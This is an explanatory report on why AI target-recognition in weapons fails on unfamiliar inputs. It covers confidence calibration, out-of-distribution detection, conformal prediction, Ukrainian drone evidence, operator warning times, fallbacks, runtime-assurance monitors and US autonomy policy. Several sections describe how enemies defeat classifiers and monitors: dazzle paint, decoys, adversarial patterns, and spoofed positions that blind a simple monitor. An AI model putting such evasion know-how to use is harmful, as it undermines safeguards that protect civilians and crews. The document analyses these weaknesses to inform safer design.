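The input is a grid of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the strength of each radar echo. The network combines these numbers in many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score, f, for each class. A formula called *softmax* then turns the raw scores into percentages. For class k out of K classes, the confidence is

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)).

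An invented classifier with three classes shows how this works.

| Raw scores for truck, bus, tank | Truck | Bus | Tank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 2, 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| −4, −6, −7 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 8, 4, 2 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In the second row the image matches every class much worse than in the first, but the confidence is the same, because softmax only compares the classes with one another. The percentages must also add up to 100, so if the camera points at a tractor, the formula divides 100 per cent among truck, bus and tank.

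Engineers can adjust the confidence scores so that about 84 per cent of the labels given with 84 per cent confidence are correct. But they can check this only on images they have, so the adjustment may not hold for other kinds of images.

### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a common type of network can rise as the input becomes less like the training data. ReLU is an operation inside the network that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores are a linear function of the input.

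Multiplying every number in an input by a larger and larger factor eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the raw scores and the gaps between them change in proportion to the factor. In the third row of the table, for example, doubling the scores raised the confidence from 84 to 98 per cent. For almost any starting input, the confidence in one class approaches 100 per cent. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays this.

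Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images, and Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a network on small photographs in ten classes, including cars, trucks, ships and aircraft, then showed it images from outside those classes. They set a confidence threshold that 95 per cent of the familiar photographs would pass and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. They repeated the test with a network trained to spread its confidence evenly across the ten classes when the input was noise.

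| Images | Average confidence, ordinary training | Passed as familiar | Average confidence, special training | Passed as familiar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar photographs | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 78% | 26% | 12% |
| Photographs from 100 other classes | 76% | 72% | 76% | 71% |
| Noise | 83% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% | 11% | 1% |

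The special training worked well against noise and house numbers without making the network less accurate on familiar photographs, but it did almost nothing for photographs of other objects. This last result matters most for a weapon, because an enemy's new vehicle will probably look more like its old vehicles than like a house number.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem in the theorem by adding an extra class whose confidence overtakes the others as the input moves far from the training data. A truck with new paint isn't far away in that sense, so the guarantee may not help. The networks in the 2018 experiments were small by current standards, so their percentages aren't reliable estimates for a modern weapon, but softmax still has no "none of these" option unless engineers add one.

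### Surroundings, new objects and deception

Target recognition can become less reliable when a familiar object appears in unfamiliar surroundings. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns among the conditions that weaken recognition. A new camera can have a similar effect. In these cases, the object still belongs to a class the system was trained to recognize, so adding training images from the new conditions should help, as long as the sensor can still pick out the object.

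A recognition system has no correct label for a new type of object. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's software has no class for it until the developers retrain the software. CSIS reports that they need about a week to collect enough recordings to do this.

A new tactic can be harder to notice than a new object. In the raid on the invented air-defence battery, every measurement of the drones was normal for an airliner until they turned, so a check for unusual data would have found nothing before then.

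An opponent can also change what the sensor receives. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian trucks painted with bold stripes, a style known as dazzle camouflage, began to appear on social media. Todd Humphreys, who led the White Sands spoofing test, explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because Ukrainian engineers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks. The Russians could then change the paint.

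An inflatable decoy tank resembles the tanks in the training images, and the better it is made, the more ordinary it looks to the classifier. Both armies use such decoys and false artillery positions, according to CSIS. The study reports that software can pick out decoys that fool the human eye, but also that decoys confound the software and engineers have to keep retraining it. These two findings may apply to different decoys.

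*Adversarial patterns* are changes calculated to alter a classifier's answer. Hein and colleagues made small changes to the pixels of familiar photographs, and the classifier's average confidence in its answers was about 100 per cent, higher than for the genuine photographs. With their special training, average confidence fell to 63 per cent, but it still separated altered photographs from genuine ones hardly better than chance. These were changes to image files. Altering a classifier's answer with paint on a truck is harder, because the paint has to work from many angles and distances and in different light.

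The evidence that the Russian stripes work is thin. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes the paint as apparently designed to confuse machine vision, and experts who spoke to the broadcaster RFE/RL gave the same explanation. The photographs show that some Russian units take the threat seriously, but not how many trucks the paint has saved. Stripes also make a truck easier for a person to spot, so the paint could backfire if a human pilot is choosing the target.

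### Checking whether an input is unfamiliar

*Out-of-distribution detection* adds a second score that measures how much an input differs from the training data. The simplest version uses the classifier's confidence and rejects any input that scores below a threshold. This method let 72 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs through in Hein's experiment. Other versions measure the distance to known examples or use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on familiar data tends to rebuild unfamiliar data badly, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

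Published work on radar mostly addresses whether an object is present. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found an autoencoder effective at separating targets from background echoes. *GEPC* (2026) used satellite-style radar images, counting empty sea as familiar and any image containing a ship as unfamiliar. An air-defence crew also needs to know whether the object is of a kind that the classifier was not trained on, which is probably harder to determine because two aircraft resemble each other more than a ship resembles waves.

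*GEPC* also tested ships from one collection of images against empty sea from another. A good result could come partly from differences between the collections, such as the sensor used, rather than from the ships. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) found that remote sensing as a whole had received relatively little attention, and listed only a handful of studies, one of them on radar images. There is therefore much less evidence for radar than for everyday photographs, and little of it involves an opponent.

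No version of the method can be expected to catch a good decoy, because a good decoy is designed to look familiar. The innovation test has the same limit when a false navigation signal agrees with the prediction.

### Ensembles and abstention

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that engineers train separately and then compare. Suppose three networks process an image of an unfamiliar vehicle. One assigns 90 per cent to truck, another 90 per cent to bus and the third 90 per cent to tank, and each assigns 5 per cent to each of the other two classes. The average is 33 per cent for every class, which reveals a disagreement that no single network's output could show.

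But networks that learned from the same images can make the same mistake. If all three assign 90 per cent to "truck", the average is still 90 per cent, whatever the vehicle is. The three satellite networks have a similar weakness, since one transmitter can falsify them together. Disagreement within an ensemble is still a useful warning when it occurs, though agreement is weaker evidence. Hein and colleagues, citing a medical study, therefore seem to go too far in writing that ensembles and similar methods cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Adding a heat sensor or a radar to an ensemble would give it a better chance against an inflatable tank than adding more copies of the same camera software.

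*Abstention* means giving no label when confidence is too low. It doesn't help when the classifier is confident but wrong, and its drawbacks depend on the weapon. If a drone hunting for trucks abstains whenever it sees a striped one, the stripes still protect the truck. When the air-defence battery's computer abstains, a person has to check the object by telephone, and the crew can check only four a minute. An enemy who learned to trigger abstention could overwhelm the crew without fooling the classifier.

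### Conformal prediction

A more formal method, *conformal prediction*, replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The guarantee, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) sets it out, is

P(the true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is an error rate that the user chooses. It holds for any classifier, however bad, which is a large part of the method's appeal. A bad classifier simply produces larger sets.

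Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled images that the network did not train on and wants α to be 10 per cent. For each image she records 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the true class, so a larger number means a worse answer. She sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest, because 90 is 90 per cent of 99 + 1. If that number is 0.70, the set for a new image contains every class with a confidence of at least 30 per cent (1 − 0.70). An image that scores 84 per cent for truck gets the set {truck}. One that scores 50 per cent for truck, 40 for bus and 10 for tank gets {truck, bus}, so the operator can see that the software can't choose between them.

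The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that every ordering of them is equally likely. An enemy who repaints his trucks breaks this condition. If an object belongs to none of the listed classes, the guarantee fails completely because no prediction set can contain the right label.

Even a change in the mix of familiar objects can break the guarantee of conformal prediction, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose nine calibration images in ten show trucks and one shows a missile launcher, and the prediction sets contain the right label for every truck but for only half of the launchers. The average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 per cent. If half of the vehicles near the front are launchers, it drops to 75 per cent, although no vehicle looks any different. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image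 Classification* (2025) reports an experiment in which the guarantee held on test images like the calibration images, but failed when the mix of diagnoses changed and also when the images came from a different source.

One proposed repair gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. If snow appears in 10 per cent of the calibration images but 50 per cent of the images at the front, each snowy image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each clear one 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), this restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the link between an image and its true label hasn't changed. Snow may leave that link intact, but decoys change it. If 95 of every 100 tank-like images used to be real tanks and only 60 are now, reweighting the images can't correct for the difference.

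Another fix is to give more weight to recent cases. This requires someone to find out soon afterwards what each object really was, which is difficult when the drone that took the picture destroyed itself and its target.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested methods for use when the mix of conditions is unknown, using images from 26 kinds of setting. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some mixes, while the three new methods met it in all of them. A version designed for the worst case also met the target but was far too cautious. In a weapon, such a method might return a set such as {truck, bus, tank} for nearly every vehicle, which would usually include the right label but be too broad to be useful. Every test mix was drawn from the same 26 settings. In Woods's terms, the new methods add valuable robustness to foreseen variety,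 but a setting outside those 26 would still be a surprise.

Conformal prediction suits tasks in which no adversary is trying to defeat the system. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to cameras that locate a runway for a landing aircraft. Engineers can photograph the runways in advance in all weathers, and the runways' appearance does not change in response to successful landings.

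### Machine-vision drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the main source of field evidence, but most of it concerns tracking rather than recognition. With VGI-9, a guidance system that CSIS describes as widely used, the pilot finds the target on a video feed, confirms it and locks on. The software flies the final stretch only after lock-on, so a decoy has to fool the pilot first. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls this arrangement "task-level autonomy". As late as July 2026, Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* reported that every drone still needed at least one human operator.

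Tracking can also fail. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Soon afterwards, according to Breaking Defense, the journalist David Hambling noticed that new Lancet videos no longer showed the "target locked" message, which suggested that the Russians had switched the feature off. The institute also cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and in May 2025 still called it "raw". The manufacturer said that drones using it had trouble following moving targets, and that small drones' cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

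Other manufacturers give much better figures. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software detects and locks on to targets from 1 kilometre and can hit vehicles moving at 64 kilometres an hour. The two accounts may describe different cameras, but neither comes with published trial data. A drone pilot whose unit had tested such systems told Euromaidan Press that they did not work well against a vehicle on uneven ground, a weakness that a test on a smooth road wouldn't reveal.

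The most quoted figure is CSIS's estimate that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It comes from interviews with users and makers, not from a controlled comparison. The same study reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it, so for them the gain would be closer to a doubling. Most of the gain also seems to come from flying on after jamming has cut the radio link. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the software can recognise a target it has never seen.

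The HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, has the most specific figures, both favourable and unfavourable. Helsing reported hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of the German newspaper's reporting, cites a Ukrainian document that recorded five hits in 14 attempts, or 36 per cent.

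With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 61 per cent, which is still well below the company's figure. But target acquisition was only one of the causes listed, along with unstable video and awkward touch controls. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) adds jamming of the link to the operator. Helsing disputes much of this reporting and says that the documented hit rate of its first flights in Ukraine was encouraging. The two sets of results fit Doyle's catch, since the better ones came from places where nobody was fighting, but they can't show how much of the gap was due to recognition.

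The technology has also spread since the more pessimistic reports. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some AI, about half a per cent of that year's total. According to Trench Art, a site that covers the war, AI guidance for the final approach became common on short-range drones in 2025 and on medium-range ones in 2026, and largely solved the problem of lost radio links. Ukraine's defence ministry makes a stronger claim, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), that onboard systems take over both navigation and targeting once a drone reaches a designated area. If that is accurate, the software as well as the pilot increasingly has to deal with decoys and striped trucks.

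### Have general models outgrown the problem?

Unlike these narrow classifiers, large general models may now be able to work out an unfamiliar situation for themselves. The best evidence for this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

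That score comes from the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can carry forward. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI had already found that two such settings tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The standard score is the fair one for comparing models, and the gap between the two scores shows how much a model's score depends on the system around it.

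The rise is large enough to refute any general claim that machines cannot cope with novelty. Astra wrote down rules for each game and revised its notes as it played. With the better harness, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. It started with no model of each game and built one that fitted, so in these games, at least, it was not literal-minded.

A battlefield differs from the games in ways that matter for target recognition. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. One has guards and moving patrols, but they follow fixed rules and, unlike an enemy, don't adapt to how Astra played the last game. The harness also supplies all the information needed to solve each game, whereas a single daytime photograph of a good inflatable tank may not contain enough information to tell it from a real one, however good the reasoning. A player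 can also learn from harmless mistakes, but a missile may get only one attempt.

Astra's run on the standard harness cost about $26,000, while one Ukrainian guidance module costs $50 to $100, including the camera. The cost of running such models may fall quickly. A small drone can't carry a model of Astra's size, and jamming can cut the drone off from a model running in a distant data centre. The scores also don't measure whether a model can predict which games it will fail, which a crew would need to know when deciding whether to trust a label. They measure only whether it finishes a game.

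General models could still reduce the problem. One trained on a wide range of pictures would probably recognise a striped truck as a truck and name far more objects than a classifier with four classes. Such a model would most likely be used in a command post, where analysts have minutes rather than seconds and can check classifications it marks as uncertain. CSIS notes that a thermal camera can show whether a vehicle has run recently. A model could flag a suspiciously tidy row of tanks and prompt analysts to send a drone with such a camera, which would add information that wasn't in the first image. The enemy could defeat this check by putting heaters in the decoys.

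## Warning, handover and fallback near the limit

Detectors can catch some false navigation signals and some unfamiliar images, but detection is useful only if a person learns of the problem in time to act or the weapon switches to safer behaviour by itself.

### What to show the crew

Results can look normal until the reserve is gone, so a crew also needs to see how hard the system is working, how much reserve remains and how fast it is changing, whether the information sources disagree, and what the automation will do next. The invented air-defence battery might display these during a raid as follows.

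| Item | Reading | What the crew can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | Three telephone checks a minute | The crew are using three quarters of their capacity |
| Remaining reserve | One check a minute | There is little room for a larger group |
| Trend | Demand rising by half a check a minute, every minute | Saturation in two minutes |
| Disagreement | Label "airliner", but no matching civil flight plan | The label may be wrong |
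| Next automatic action | No launch against this object | The crew must intervene if they want to fire |

The trend in spare capacity shows a crew when it will run out. A crew with a quarter of their capacity free may feel comfortable until they see that it will last only two minutes.

A missing flight plan might reveal a single drone that flies like an airliner, which the first three readings would not. On the USS Gettysburg, replies from the identification system did not always match the radar data. A running count of the mismatches would have given the operators a reason to doubt what "unknown" meant.

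Operators most need to know what the automation will do next when a routine step has a large effect. The order to make the Patriot launchers ready was such a step before the loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. An on-screen warning that the computer would fire once the launchers were ready might have saved the pilot.

Five readings for every object would overwhelm a busy crew, so the display should draw attention to a reading only when someone has to respond. Designers need to know how long a response takes before they can set that threshold.

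### How much warning a person needs

A warning is useful to a person only if

warning time > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act.

The warning time ends at the last moment when an action can still change the result, which may be well before impact. The time needed to act includes any delay in the radio link.

People waiting for a sound in the laptop handover experiment took control about a second after it sounded, whereas unsuspecting pilots in the Delft simulator took about 20 seconds to mention a failing engine. A designer who measures reactions in a test where everyone is waiting for the alarm will underestimate how long a crew needs at the end of a quiet night shift.

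Two hypothetical weapons show how much the operator's time to respond can vary. The first is a *loitering munition*, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It flies at 30 metres a second and recognises a possible target 3 kilometres away, 100 seconds before impact. The operator can call off the attack until five seconds before impact. If the munition immediately warns that the object looks unfamiliar, the operator has 95 seconds to decide.

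The other weapon defends a ship against a missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second. The ship's radar detects the missile at 30 kilometres, and an interceptor has to hit it at least 6 kilometres away, which means within 24 seconds. The interceptor needs 7.5 seconds to get there, and the computer needs 5 seconds to establish a track and classify it, which leaves 11.5 seconds for a person.

| | Loitering munition (seconds) | Defence against a missile (seconds) |
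| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning time | 95 | 11.5 |
| Notice | 10 | 2 |
| Understand | 30 | 8 |
| Decide | 20 | 4 |
| Act | 5 | 1 |
| Total needed | 65 | 15 |
| Margin | +30 | −3.5 |

The munition's margin of 30 seconds has to cover variation between operators. If total response time follows a normal distribution with a mean of 65 seconds and a standard deviation of 15, about 98 per cent of responses come in time. If the warning came at 2 kilometres instead of 3, the operator would have about 62 seconds, and only around 41 per cent of responses would come in time. An operator supervising several munitions might also get two warnings at once, and would then need 130 seconds to deal with both.

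A loitering munition can solve most of these problems by circling again before it attacks. A two-minute circle uses some fuel and gives the operator two more minutes to respond. Designers can therefore make the munition wait for an answer before attacking, as long as the target won't drive away in the meantime.

In the ship's case, even an alert and well-trained operator needs 3.5 seconds more than the missile leaves. Cutting the eight seconds for understanding would fit the response into the available time, but the operator would then be approving the computer's label without examining it. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, criticised the way Patriot crews supervised their system for much the same reason.

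If a radar aircraft detected the missile at 60 kilometres, the operator would have 41.5 seconds, which is enough. Without such an aircraft, people have to make their judgement before the attack. The captain can limit automatic fire to a certain direction, speed and height for a set period, and switch it off when friendly aircraft are due back. A warning that the identification system is failing would come too late to affect a particular shot, but the captain can still use it to change those settings.

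### Staged fallbacks

If nobody can respond in time, the weapon needs a fallback, a restricted behaviour for when it can no longer be relied on to do its full task. The main options differ in how much capability they remove and in what must still work for the weapon to carry them out.

| Fallback | What the weapon does | What it still needs | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower authority | Attacks fewer kinds of target, or only in a smaller area or period | A reliable way to apply the limit | Enemies outside the limit are safe |
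| Request for input | Waits for a person's decision | A link, time and an operator who is free | Jamming can block it |
| Hold fire | Keeps tracking but does not shoot | Very little | A real attacker may get through |
| Loiter | Circles away from the target | Fuel and a rough idea of position | Air defences can shoot it down |
| Return | Flies to a preset place | Accurate navigation | False signals can lead it elsewhere |
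| Self-neutralise | Disarms or destroys itself | A working fuse and an empty place to fall | The weapon is lost, and debris may hurt someone |

A fallback must not depend on whatever has just failed. A munition that detects possible spoofing shouldn't use satellite navigation to return home. In Iran's disputed account, it captured the American RQ-170 drone by exploiting this kind of weakness. Nor can a munition rely on help from an operator if it has lost its link or has too little fuel to wait for a reply.

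Narrowing the system's authority often preserves the most military value. If the battery's crew stop trusting its labels for slow aircraft, they could still let it fire automatically at anything descending at 1,500 metres a second, since no airliner can do that. But this would not have protected the F/A-18 in 2003, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

It makes sense to use reversible fallbacks first. Suppose a loitering munition has fuel for 20 minutes and needs eight to return, plus two in reserve. It can signal its crew for a decision and circle for up to ten minutes. If no answer comes and its terrain matching still works, it returns. If it can't establish its position, it disarms itself over an area the crew chose before launch as empty.

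The weapon also needs a rule for resuming its full task. If it restricts itself when the reserve falls below 0.3 and regains its authority as soon as the reserve rises above 0.3, it may switch back and forth every few seconds, and the operator won't know which mode it is in. Requiring the reserve to reach 0.5 before authority returns would largely prevent this.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

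*Runtime assurance* lets engineers limit what a complex controller can do even if they cannot predict everything it will do. They add a backup controller and a monitor, both simple enough to check thoroughly. The complex controller keeps control as long as the monitor calculates that the backup could still rescue the system. Just before a rescue becomes impossible, the monitor switches control to the backup.

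The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement, called Auto GCAS, on F-16s since 2014. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control. Here the "complex controller" is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness.

The same principle could keep a drone inside a permitted area. Suppose the drone flies at 50 metres a second and its backup controller can turn it at a 45-degree bank. The turn's radius is v²/g = 2,500/9.81, or about 255 metres. The monitor checks the drone's position once a second, during which the drone covers 50 metres, and the measured position may be wrong by another 50. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 255 + 50 + 50 = 355 metres from the edge of the area. This works regardless of how the main controller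 chooses its route, which may come from a neural network with millions of settings.

But the monitor has an envelope too. If false satellite signals place the drone 600 metres further inside the area than it is, the monitor will not intervene until the drone is already 245 metres outside, even though its calculation is correct for the position it received. A separate terrain match could reveal the discrepancy, but the monitor would then depend on the map, the weather and a more complex sensor, which would make it harder to check.

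Some limits are much easier to write down than others. Engineers can define a permitted area in coordinates, but they have no simple formula for whether a vehicle is an ambulance. A monitor that checks a target's speed, height and location against its label would catch a "truck" moving at 300 kilometres an hour, but not an ambulance labelled as a truck. To recognise ambulances, the monitor would itself need to be a learned classifier, and it would lose the simplicity that made engineers trust it.

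Simple override software can also cause accidents, as MCAS did, so backup controllers need limits on their authority too. A monitor should also report when it intervenes. If it rescues a drone from the edge of its area ten times in a week, every flight will look successful, and nobody will know that the main controller is getting worse unless someone counts the rescues.

### When most alarms are false

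A monitor that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose 1 engagement in 500 is outside the weapon's competence envelope. The monitor raises an alarm in 95 per cent of those engagements and, by mistake, in 2 per cent of the others. The chance that an alarm is true is

(0.002 × 0.95) / (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.02) = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent. In 10,000 engagements, 20 are outside the envelope and the monitor catches 19 of them. It also raises about 200 false alarms in the other 9,980.

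| Case | True alarms in 10,000 engagements | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor as described | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| Monitor catches every case | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.2% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Two independent monitors must both raise the alarm | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Enemy pushes 1 engagement in 10 outside the envelope | 950 | 180 | 84% |

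Reducing false alarms makes a large difference here, while improving detection makes almost none. Requiring two monitors to agree works well only if their errors are independent, and two monitors that share a camera may both raise an alarm whenever the lens gets wet.

The alarm raises the chance that an engagement is outside the envelope from 0.2 per cent to 9 per cent. There are still about 10.5 false alarms for each true one, so if every engagement outside the envelope would be a mistake, holding fire is worthwhile on average only when a mistaken attack is at least 10.5 times as bad as a missed opportunity. That condition may well hold for a loitering munition aimed at a truck on a road that civilians use, because another munition can attack the truck tomorrow. It probably doesn't hold for a ship facing an apparent missile, if a hit could kill dozens of sailors and the missile might instead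 be a friendly jet with two people on board.

The same arithmetic supports mild fallbacks. Asking a person about 219 objects in 10,000 engagements, at 65 seconds each, takes about four hours of attention. If weapons destroyed themselves at every alarm, their owners would lose ten or eleven good weapons for each bad engagement they prevented.

Crews may stop taking the alarm seriously after ten false ones in a row. This is most dangerous when an enemy discovers the weapon's limits, because the share of engagements outside the envelope can then rise sharply, making most alarms true. Crews can detect this change from a rise in the number of alarms. The monitor normally raises about two per 100 engagements, so 11 per 100 would be a good reason to take them seriously again. The crew would see no such rise if the enemy used decoys that the monitor can't tell from real targets, because the 95 per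 cent detection rate would no longer apply.

### Military objections

A commander could reasonably object that fallbacks give the enemy an easy defence. If striped paint or a weak spoofing signal makes a munition hold fire, the enemy can protect a depot without shooting anything down. Designers can reduce this benefit by choosing a fallback that still allows some attacks. For example, if a munition's software flags its camera data as unreliable, the munition could still attack fixed coordinates that a person approved before launch, provided its navigation is sound. Spoofing also exposes the enemy, because other weapons can home in on the transmitter.

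This reply is only partly satisfactory, because an enemy will sometimes succeed in provoking a fallback, and the force using the weapon will lose some attacks it could have made. But if the same weapon had no fallback, an enemy might trick it into hitting a decoy, a neighbouring country or its own side, which would usually gain the enemy more than provoking a hold.

Visible signs that a weapon is near its limit can also help the enemy. If a drone climbs and starts circling whenever its navigation sources disagree, an enemy can see that the spoofing has worked and adjust the signal until the drone stops reacting. Even published footage can reveal such behavior, as Russia's Lancet videos apparently did. Engineers can make a fallback look like ordinary flight and warn the operator over an encrypted link. They can also vary the thresholds that trigger the fallback so that the enemy can't learn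 a fixed value, although this would make the weapon harder for its own crew to predict.

An enemy can also cut the link, so the crew have to decide before launch what the weapon does without one. Suppose 100 munitions lose contact over an area where 90 of the vehicles they would attack are military and ten are civilian. Holding fire by default would spare the ten civilian vehicles but let the enemy protect the 90 military ones by jamming. If the default were to attack, jamming would give the weapons more freedom of action just when there is evidence of enemy interference. Holding fire seems right here. In open sea, attacking may be acceptable for a limited time if the crew have confirmed that there are only warships.

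The hardest objection to answer is that not firing can also kill people, as it did at Dhahran in 1991. A designer who treats inaction as automatically safe for a defensive weapon ignores the deaths from attacks the weapon fails to stop. This is a good argument against a universal rule to hold fire, but it supports early warnings. At Dhahran, a warning would have given the crew time to restart the computer between attacks.

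American leaders have applied similar reasoning to buying equipment. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memo is about approvals and doesn't change the rules on when crews may fire. It allows interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, so crews may get a system before its documentation is complete. That could save lives if drones are already attacking, but it makes accurate warnings from the equipment more important. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

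### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Many of the directive's rules apply to both.

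The directive requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Of the fallbacks above, the department requires at least holding fire or asking a person.

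The directive defines an *unintended engagement* as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Its definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a manufacturer can't excuse a mistaken attack by arguing that the enemy acted unexpectedly. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so weapons aren't required to avoid all risk by never firing. It gives no figure for what is acceptable.

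The rules on displays are fairly general. The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, give "transparent feedback on system status", and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The first requirement would have addressed the confusion over the Patriot launchers in 2003. The rules do not specifically require the interface to show how much reserve remains, how it is changing or whether sources disagree, so a screen that shows only the current mode could arguably satisfy them.

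A more basic weakness of the terminate-or-ask rule is that it works only if the weapon can detect that it has exceeded its limits. A munition that has left its permitted area will still calculate that it is complying if it accepts a false position inside that area. The same error occurs if its classifier mislabels an ambulance as a permitted target. The requirement to withstand countermeasures covers these cases in principle, but it relies on testers having thought of them.

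Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. They must approve it again if changes, such as in the expected countermeasures, are so large that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this review only. These weapons defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against time-critical or saturation attacks, and they target objects rather than people. They must still follow the terminate-or-ask rule and the interface rules. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

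This exemption fits the ship's problem, where an operator has too little time to approve each shot. However, the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let a person step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. With 11.5 seconds available and 15 needed, the operator would have little chance to stop the first shot, but could still stop later ones, such as the Gettysburg's second.

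### A revision that is due

President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this. The directive apparently did not change in 2025, because AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described the 2023 version as current.

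No revised text seems to have become public by mid-November, but one may exist, since the Pentagon has recently changed related guidance without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military approved new targeting doctrine in April that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Under the warning-time condition, monitoring gives a person control only when they have time to understand the machine's action and stop it, and they will have enough time less often as the action gets faster.

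The debate over the update is partly about what the directive should cover. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software from sensor to strike should count as a weapon system. This would matter for warnings, because a classification error may begin in targeting software far from the missile, and the current directive excludes systems that are not weapons. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the existing definitions.

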